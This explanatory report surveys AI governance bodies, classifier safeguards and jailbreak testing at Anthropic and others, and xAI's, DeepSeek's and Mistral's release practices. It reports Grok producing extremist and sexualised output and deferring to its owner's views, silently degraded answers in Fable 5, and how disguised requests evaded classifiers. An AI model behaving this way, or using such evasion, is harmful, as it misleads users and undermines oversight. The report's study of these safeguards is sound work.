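Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over its board rather than over releases. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed it to select and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors.

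The Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in 2026, which gave its appointees a majority on the board, according to Anthropic. Before he joined, the board had six members, including the siblings and co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. If the directors appointed by the Trust act together, they can now outvote the founders and the investors' representative, and could in principle replace the chief executive.

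Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no general power to stop a model's launch. It would have to persuade or replace the directors it appointed, which may be too slow if the launch is two weeks away. It has a direct say in such decisions only when Anthropic justifies a risk mainly by pointing to its competitors.

Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, added a requirement that Anthropic brief the trustees regularly. It also lets them request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers Anthropic selects need their approval. These additions are useful because the policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances, and a company choosing its own reviewer might look for a lenient one. Anthropic's management could refuse a request for a review, but would find it awkward to do so when the trustees choose most of the board.

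The trustees need this help because their experience is mostly outside AI research. The chair, Buddy Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic announced Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, as a trustee to add experience in that field. In January 2026 the Trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, according to Anthropic (2026). The trustees are well placed to notice a weak argument or a conflict of interest, but less able to tell when an experiment is missing.

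The Trust is not known to have ever opposed management. Its clearest opportunity to do so was probably in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause. The policy then in force required the board to consult the Trust about changes. The trustees may have agreed with the change, and there were serious arguments for it. If they objected, they did so privately and without success.

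The Trust's position is not completely secure either, because a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision in case the experiment went wrong, which is sensible for an untried structure. But trustees who angered nearly all the investors could lose their authority, much as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

None of the other six developers is known to have a comparable body with legal power over management. Such a body would not be secure at Meta, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace any director who tries to restrain him.

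### Ethics councils at Google, DeepMind and Microsoft

DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board when Google bought the laboratory in 2014. In 2019, the *Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported that an unpublished agreement would give this board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Google never named the board's members, and there is no public record of any decision the board made. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google ended the talks in 2021 and that a council of mostly Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

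DeepMind had more success with a smaller body. In 2016 it asked a group of unpaid outsiders to review its health business, which was handling hospital patients' records. The reviewers could commission audits and publish their findings. Their annual reports criticised the company, and they told the public more than the grander ethics board ever did. The panel ended after Google decided in 2018 to absorb the health business, which the reviewers could not prevent.

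Google announced an external advisory council on AI in March 2019, with eight members and four meetings planned for that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The company had chosen the members without securing its employees' support. The council had no legal standing, so Google could dissolve it simply by publishing a blog post.

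Microsoft's Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee has lasted much longer. Microsoft set it up in 2017, with members from inside the company, to advise senior leaders on difficult uses of AI. In 2018, GeekWire reported that its co-chair, Eric Horvitz, said Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's recommendations. He said other contracts limited how customers could use the technology, for example by banning its use for facial recognition. Horvitz did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot check how much money was involved, but this is the clearest report of a developer losing business on the advice of an ethics committee.

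Aether probably benefited from being part of the company. Its members knew the products, and sales staff could bring them specific contracts to consider. The disadvantage was that they advised the executives who made decisions about their careers.

### OpenAI's expert councils

OpenAI created its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, while facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The eight members include specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* (Becker's Behavioral Health). OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally when it developed parental controls for ChatGPT.

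OpenAI resisted their advice more when it conflicted with a product. The company planned to let verified adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the council had unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January, and that OpenAI had still intended to go ahead after a delay. Later that month the company shelved the feature indefinitely. The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but other people had objected too, so it is hard to say how much difference the council made.

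OpenAI announced a second group, the Frontier Risk Council, in December 2025, when it began planning on the assumption that its new models could reach its High level for cyberattacks. The council was to bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with OpenAI's teams (Coulton, Bloomberg, 2025). There is no public record of any advice it gave before or after the Hugging Face incident, although its members should understand that kind of problem best.

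Advisers may also make a recommendation after the company has already decided. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. In July, a commission that OpenAI had convened urged it to remain under nonprofit control because its technology was "too consequential" to leave to a corporation alone, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*.

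### Information and leverage

| Body | Who appoints its members | What it sees | What it can order | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | The existing directors | What management reported | The chief executive's removal | Dismissed Altman, who returned within five days |
| Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Safety evaluations before major releases; company board papers, through the chair | Stronger protections, or a halt to a release | Two formal requests for delay |
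| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Changes to its share of the board | Appointed a majority of directors |
| Google's external council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, as it never met | Nothing | None |
| Aether | Microsoft | Difficult uses that staff refer to it | Nothing | Microsoft gave up sales on its advice |
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Plans that OpenAI shares with it | Nothing | Advised on parental controls; opposed sexual conversations |

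Sceptics can point out that all of these bodies depend on the company they are supposed to check. Their members usually have other jobs and see mainly what management prepares for them. If they object, the company still controls the staff, computers and money. A chief executive can disband an advisory council, and the events of 2023 suggest that one may also be able to outlast a board. On this view, the bodies may even do harm, because regulators and customers become less vigilant when they hear that distinguished people are overseeing the company.

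An oversight body can change a decision without openly overruling management, in ways that would not make the news. Executives who know they must brief Kolter's committee before a launch have a reason to run the missing test first, and the committee's requests for data have delayed models without any formal order. A director appointed by the Trust can ask questions that a founder's friend might avoid.

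Smaller powers are also easier to use. By dismissing Altman, the board forced every employee to choose a side within days. A committee that delays one model for three weeks asks much less of employees, and most would probably stay at the company. OpenAI's committee also has better legal support. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whereas the directors in 2023 had no support from a regulator.

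The reply is convincing for launches, which have a finished model, a known date and a report to read. It is weaker for decisions during training and testing, which staff make every day and may not recognise as important. Regular briefings help only if somebody puts the strange message board on the agenda. For that, the overseers would need staff inside the company who could look at incident logs without asking management first.

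These bodies would also need to publish more. DeepMind's health reviewers had no power to stop anything, but the company knew that their criticism would be published. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust regularly tells the public when it has disagreed with management. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use its first annual mission report, which its agreement with California requires, to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority. The group also wants confirmation that the committee's contractual rights will survive OpenAI's planned public share sale, which would give many more investors a reason to resent a delay.

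## Filters, monitoring and access limits around the product

A board or launch committee reviews a model a few times a year. Once the model is on sale, people send it millions of requests a day, and the developer needs an automatic way to handle the few that are dangerous. Even companies with elaborate review procedures rely on product-level filtering for this.

### The layers a request passes through

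If someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the first protection is the model's training. Staff reward the model for declining such requests, so it will usually refuse a direct one. These refusals cost almost nothing to run, but people keep finding ways to get models to answer anyway. Researchers call such a trick a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a dangerous subject.

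The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company, or a business building on its model, places ahead of every conversation. It might include an instruction to give suicidal users a helpline number. Staff can rewrite it in minutes, whereas retraining the model takes much longer. But it works only if the model follows it, so a jailbreak that defeats the training will often defeat the system prompt too.

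Classifiers are harder to manipulate than the model itself because they only have to detect forbidden content. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway through.

All of these layers deal with one conversation at a time. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, such as a user who spends an afternoon rephrasing the same refused question. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported work on biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). In a threat intelligence report that month, Anthropic (2026) argued that AI helps attackers at every stage of a cyberattack, not only in writing the code that breaks in. Many of those stages,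 such as drafting an email or sorting files, look ordinary on their own, so a filter that checks requests one at a time will miss them.

Monitoring also requires the company to keep records. Anthropic made 30-day traffic retention mandatory when it launched its strongest models in June 2026, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Customers with confidential data have good reason to dislike this.

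When monitoring flags an account, an employee may read the conversations and decide whether to warn the user, restrict the account or close it. People are often better than a classifier at telling a novelist researching a poisoning from someone planning one, but they are slow and expensive.

Access tiers determine what each customer can do. A company might verify that a customer is a vaccine laboratory and then relax some filters for it, or withhold a risky feature from customers it has not verified.

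### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit and forbid. It permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model not trained to refuse then wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, added harmless material from contractors, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the result. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

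To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but a fault in the surrounding software had let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier flagged its answer.

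The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable, so the researchers trained a lighter version to block information about chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it. The classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused from 14 percent to more than 95 percent. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. These modest increases in refusals and computing power therefore come from a different system than the one human attackers tested. Participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

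The successor came in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could beat the older design by disguising a request or an answer so that neither looked harmful by itself. The new classifier reads the answer together with the question. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it used 50 percent more computing power than the older pair.

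To reduce computation, the researchers put a first check, called a probe, in front of the larger classifier. The probe uses much less computation because it applies a simple formula to numbers already calculated inside Claude to produce its answer. It averages its scores over a stretch of text, so one alarming word is not enough to trigger it. If the average passes a set limit, the exchange goes to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55 percent of the weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone.

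Anthropic ran this system on a month of real traffic without blocking anyone. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent.

| | No classifiers | First generation, 2025 | Second generation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded in automated tests | 86% | 4.4% | No figure for the same test |
| Real traffic refused because of the classifiers | None | 0.38% | 0.05% |
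| Extra computing power | None | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Tests by human attackers | None in these studies | Over 3,000 hours, on the prototype | About 1,700 hours |

The reduction in computation is impressive, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues found that an updated version of the old design refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic, so most of the drop from 0.38 percent did not come from the new architecture. Human attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old design. At the old rate they would have found three or four, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be roughly one in nine. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in this round, but experts working outside the bounty programme had found some for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort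 and automated tools.

### Why a good filter blocks so many harmless requests

When dangerous conversations are very rare, a filter with an error rate of only 0.4 percent can block far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. A service might have 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. If its filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the rest, which is close to what Anthropic measured for its first generation, it will stop 950 dangerous conversations and miss 50. It will also block about 400,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked conversation in 420 will be dangerous.

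Catching more of the dangerous conversations would barely change this ratio. A filter that caught all 1,000 would still block 400,000 harmless ones, because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one. To improve the ratio, the company has to reduce false alarms.

A company can block fewer harmless conversations by narrowing the filter. If it applies the filter only to advanced biology and chemistry, and these make up 1 percent of conversations, the same error rate blocks about 4,000 harmless conversations a day. This works only if the dangerous requests fall within that 1 percent, and it leaves every other kind of harm to the model's training and to account monitoring. This tradeoff is part of the reason companies reserve their strictest classifiers for a few subjects, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

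The other way is to add a second stage. With Anthropic's proportions, the first stage would pass 5.5 million of the 100 million conversations to a better classifier without blocking any. If that classifier wrongly blocked about one in 110, the company would block 50,000 harmless conversations instead of 400,000. But a dangerous conversation is blocked only if both stages recognise it. If each independently catches 95 percent, the pair catches only about 90 percent. The first stage therefore needs a very low threshold for flagging conversations, which is acceptable because users never notice the flags.

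Human reviewers could not check every blocked conversation. At five minutes each, that would take more than 4,000 people working eight hours a day with the original filter, and about 530 with the two-stage system. In practice, people can review only a small selection, such as accounts that repeatedly set off the filter.

Repeated attempts are also why filters need account monitoring. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting past the filter each time, and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give him a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But he will probably also leave more than a dozen blocked attempts on his account. False alarms are also concentrated on certain accounts. A virologist may trigger the filter every day, so checking her identity once and moving her to a different access tier can prevent many errors.

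### The filters of four other companies

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. Cunningham and colleagues point out that its first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of an attack. Checking the topic is simpler, but it sends many ordinary homework questions to the second stage, which takes more compute.

The companies also offer more general filters to businesses that build products on their models. Who controls the settings varies widely between companies, according to their developer documentation.

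| Company | What it offers | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A free tool that scores text and images for categories such as violence and self-harm | The business, which decides what to do with the scores |
| Google | Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content in Gemini | The business, except for built-in protections such as those for child safety |
| Microsoft | Cloud filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on both requests and answers | The business within limits; Microsoft has to approve switching them off |
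| Meta | Llama Guard, a classifier that anyone can download and run alongside a model | Whoever runs the model |

Google's adjustable filters for Gemini rate content by how likely it is to be harmful, while Microsoft's rate it by how severe the harm is. An obvious but mild insult would score high on Google's scale and low on Microsoft's, whereas a passage that might be encouraging suicide could score low on Google's and high on Microsoft's. Microsoft's approach seems better suited to rare, serious harms, although a severity score is only useful if the classifier interprets the passage correctly.

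The default settings matter at least as much, because many businesses never change them. Microsoft blocks content of medium and high severity unless a customer chooses otherwise. Google left its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, relying on the models' training and built-in protections. A business that wants an uncensored product can therefore get much further with Google before it needs Google's approval. Each company tests its filters on its own examples, so it is hard to tell whose filters work best.

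### Who writes the rules

All of these measurements compare a filter's decisions with a standard the company wrote. If the standard is bad, a filter can enforce it perfectly and still allow serious harm.

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to Reuters, the standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, although they prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

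Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on romantic conversations with children, Meta removed them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Meta later introduced further protections for teenage users.

A classifier trained on these standards would have labeled the conversations with children acceptable, and tests of its accuracy would not have revealed a problem. Several departments had signed off on the standards, so the engineers were not acting without supervision. It is not publicly known how carefully each department read the document. In a text that long, a lawyer may check for legal exposure and a policy specialist for political trouble, and each may assume that someone else is considering the risk to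 children.

Outsiders could not object to Meta's rules because they had never seen them. Sharma and colleagues published the full constitutions for their classifiers, and OpenAI publishes a long document on how its models should behave. If Meta had published its rules, a parent or a paediatrician would probably have spotted the mistake within minutes, though publication alone does not make rules good. Companies have a reason to withhold the finer details of weapons filters, because those details could help an attacker, but that reason hardly applies to rules about how a chatbot should talk to children.

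### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed a much stricter access limit in April 2026 by keeping its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale. Early results had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before making it widely available to staff, on 24 February. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The company gave access to a small number of partners, including Amazon Web Services, under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair such flaws first.

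Limiting access made sense here because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same work as finding one to exploit it. A classifier often can't determine from a request which the user intends, but the user's identity is a fairly good guide. Anthropic could then relax its filters for the group with access. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the system card, explains that classifiers monitored the partners' use of the model for abuse but did not block it.

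Anthropic states in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. The company's leaders could therefore have sold the model to everyone without breaking the policy, so one of the most cautious releases of the year depended on their judgement.

The restriction also meant that organisations outside the group had to wait for others to find flaws in the software they used. An unauthorised group may have gained access within days of the launch, according to a headline in the trade publication VKTR. This is less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic can cut off an account, but restricting access to a small group protects the public only if the company controls who is in it.

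### From restricted access to filtered release

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters that passed risky requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those filters, went to existing partners and other vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). VKTR reported that Anthropic also planned a tier for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep those for cyberattacks.

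Passing a request to a weaker model makes a false alarm much less annoying, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic could therefore set the filters very cautiously. They were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*, and Anthropic warned that they might sometimes block harmless requests. A session can contain many requests, so this upper limit isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent for the earlier classifiers.

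Fable 5 showed users when the weaker model was answering, but it also had safeguards they could not see that made it less useful for developing frontier models. Critics including the research firm SemiAnalysis called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the launch, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). The criticism was justified because customers who unknowingly get worse work may rely on it, whereas a visible block lets them complain or use another tool.

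The next day, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by shutting them off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a way past Fable 5's filters. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had reported thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but it had never promised that every individual jailbreak would fail. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with another classifier, which might block more harmless requests.

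Five weeks later, Anthropic loosened its biology filters, cutting the number of blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms while still refusing work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The main practical advantage of filters over a written policy is that staff can tighten or loosen them this quickly. But the protection that reviewers approved in June may be quite different by August, so someone has to decide which adjustments are large enough to need a new review.

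Inadequate filters caused the pause in general releases that Anthropic disclosed in November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

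### When filters can stand in for review

Filters can provide most of the protection when the harm is visible in a single exchange and the developer runs the model on its own computers. A sexual image of a real person, like those xAI's Grok image tools produced, is harmful regardless of the user's earlier conversations, and a classifier can check each image before anyone sees it. If the filter misses something, staff can correct it the same day. A committee meeting before launch cannot predict every request, so a good filter may protect people from such harms better than a longer review.

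Classifiers can miss harms that build up over months. A chatbot might agree with a deluded user every day without writing a single sentence that a classifier would flag. The company could scan the whole history, much as OpenAI began to monitor entire sessions of its long-running model. But it would need a standard for when companionship becomes harmful, and it would have to read many private conversations. It can probably do more by training the model not to flatter users and by refusing to launch it until long simulated conversations show that the training worked.

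Filters can also fail to cover use inside the company. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms that contractors use to rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a warning. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often too loosely to stop even an attacker with basic technical training.

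When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. These results are reassuring, but Anthropic had been lucky. Midway through this period, it published excellent measurements of its second-generation classifiers, which did not apply to traffic that never reached a classifier. A reviewer who asked who had access to the models and which filters covered each route might have found the gap within a day.

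When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of the filters. Meta can publish its Llama Guard filter alongside a Llama model, and a responsible business will use both, but someone with worse intentions can download the model alone and train away its refusals on a few rented chips. The developer has no accounts to monitor and no access to withdraw, so before publishing the weights it has to judge the model's dangers as if there were no filters.

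## Release with few constraints

DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of many of their models without a public framework for judging the dangers before release. xAI, by contrast, runs its leading models on its own computers, so it could review and filter them as heavily as its rivals do. Instead, it has several times changed a product and then fixed it after a public outcry.

### xAI's framework

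xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and gave itself until 10 May to finish it. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that it had missed the deadline, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI (2025) published the finished *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August. In a renamed version of 30 December, xAI adapted it to California's new law, and xAI (2026) replaced that with a third version, in force since 30 June.

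The 2025 versions deal with malicious use and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI worked with specialists such as the biosecurity group SecureBio to identify the steps an attacker would need to take, from planning through growing a pathogen in animal cells, and it filtered conversations about those steps. For cyberattacks, it relied on training the model to refuse, because outside tests had found its models weaker than a human professional. xAI also counted Grok's public replies on X as a safeguard. Anyone can see a bad reply and complain, and xAI wrote that this helped it find risks faster.

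| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on answers to forbidden biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
| Limit on dishonest answers under pressure | Fewer than 1 in 2 | Fewer than 1 in 2 | No figure |
| Tests | Named public tests of virology, weapons knowledge, laboratory work, hacking and honesty | The same | Public and internal tests, mostly unnamed |
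| Size of disaster it concentrates on | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| View of hacking ability | xAI's models are below a human professional | The same | Frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help |
| Who decides on a release | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The two numerical limits were weak measures of danger. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK, the honesty test behind the second limit, has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that is honest about facts might still copy itself to another computer given the chance. Outsiders could at least check the limits, but xAI has now dropped both.

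In other respects the June version is stricter. xAI promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it requires evaluation before public release. In December it wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. The company now plans to estimate how likely and how severe each kind of harm is, and to add a safety margin. This partly addresses the Future of Life Institute's complaint, based on evidence from before the new version, that xAI's thresholds did not bind it.

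xAI refers to "risk tiers" without specifying any, and it leaves the final decision to an "overall judgment" without saying whose. An earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute had found no body at xAI responsible for overseeing the framework. The company assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but doesn't name them. Under the December version, they also audited whether the company was following the framework, so they would have been checking their own work. The framework has no procedure for settling a disagreement between a risk owner and a product manager about a launch. xAI also says only that it "may" shut a system down, even after finding that keeping it running would unjustifiably increase a risk.

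The framework's coverage also has gaps. xAI names harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks but sets out specific measures only for the other three. The four risks don't include the automation of AI research, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track. No version of the framework addresses political propaganda or sexual images, the failures for which Grok is best known.

### The altered instructions of 2025

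On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation in the early hours, bypassing its usual code review. The company corrected the prompt within the day. There had been a warning in February, when an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

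After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These were sensible fixes for the lack of a check before release. No regulator appears to have taken formal action.

The gate did not prevent a worse failure two months later. In early July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. An update late on 7 July also restored old instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off Grok's replies about 16 hours after the update and apologised four days later. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate.

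This time xAI did not blame a rogue employee. The checks it had promised in May covered who could change Grok's instructions, but could do little if nobody tested what an approved change would do. A few hours of trial conversations with hostile users, on a copy of Grok that could not post, would probably have exposed the problem. xAI's promise to publish the prompts did help, because reporters could see which line it had added and then removed.

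xAI launched Grok 4 the next day, on 9 July. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that it had done so without a system card, and that the company said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. Users soon noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. xAI explained that Grok knew which company had made it and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with them. The company "tweaked the prompts", as Nolan quotes it, within a week of the launch. The system card took much longer. xAI published it, its first for any model, together with the framework on 20 August, six weeks after people had started using Grok 4. During those weeks outsiders had no results from the company on whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

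### The sexualised images of early 2026

In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. Soon people were replying to photographs of real women on X by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the results in public. Some of the pictures showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated this figure from a sample, so the true number could be quite different.

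Users needed only a photograph and a few words, not a jailbreak. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia's attorney general alleges that xAI's system prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was under age. Such an instruction may have been meant to stop Grok from refusing harmless requests about adults, but it was reckless in a tool that edited strangers' photographs.

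Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that for most of 2025 two or three people worked on xAI's team for preventing major harms, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. X, the social network, was legally required in Europe to assess the risks of its services every year. It had produced three such reports without assessing Grok, and one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. xAI revised its framework on 30 December, while users were making the images, but did not mention them.

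The first restriction came on 9 January, when X limited Grok's image tools to paying users. This had some value because payment leaves a record of who made an image, but Virginia argues in its lawsuit that "it simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January, about two weeks into the episode, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that this was misleading because users could still make such images in Grok's separate app and on its website. In June, five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated material still on the platform.

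xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tools. It closes accounts, notifies the police and wants the people responsible prosecuted. Some of them certainly committed crimes, but the company's explanation is hard to reconcile with a tool that carried out plain requests from anyone, and that xAI had marketed as a tool that would answer the "spicy" questions other systems reject.

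Regulators reacted quickly at first. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews, then opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Progress then slowed, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update, on 14 October, with no finding about the images. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content after X repaired an unrelated fault in its age checks. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, but the law lets it examine only what X did about the spread of the images. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom cannot use the same investigation to examine xAI, which built the tool.

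The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws, and New Mexico followed on 1 December, according to Willis (2026) in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*.

There are some signs of change. Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that, when the company launched the model in September 2026, it claimed record results on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests about biology and hacking. If so, xAI has put real work into its filters, though neither test covers images or shows who approves a launch. However, a former engineer alleges that xAI fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety, as Mullick (2026) reported in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety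 concerns*.

### DeepSeek and Mistral

Chinese law places constraints on DeepSeek that American developers do not face. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to respect "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also assess the service's security and register it with the authorities.

The technical standard that accompanies these rules requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. Few Western frameworks set such definite numbers or limit how often a model may refuse harmless questions.

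Many of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and leaks of personal data, would concern regulators in any country. Others involve criticism of the state. These rules make DeepSeek's own chatbot one of the more heavily filtered products among the eight companies, at least on politics, but they cover much less of the risk that a model could help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. The Future of Life Institute credits Chinese developers mainly with the effects of their regulatory environment and urges DeepSeek to go beyond passive deference to the government.

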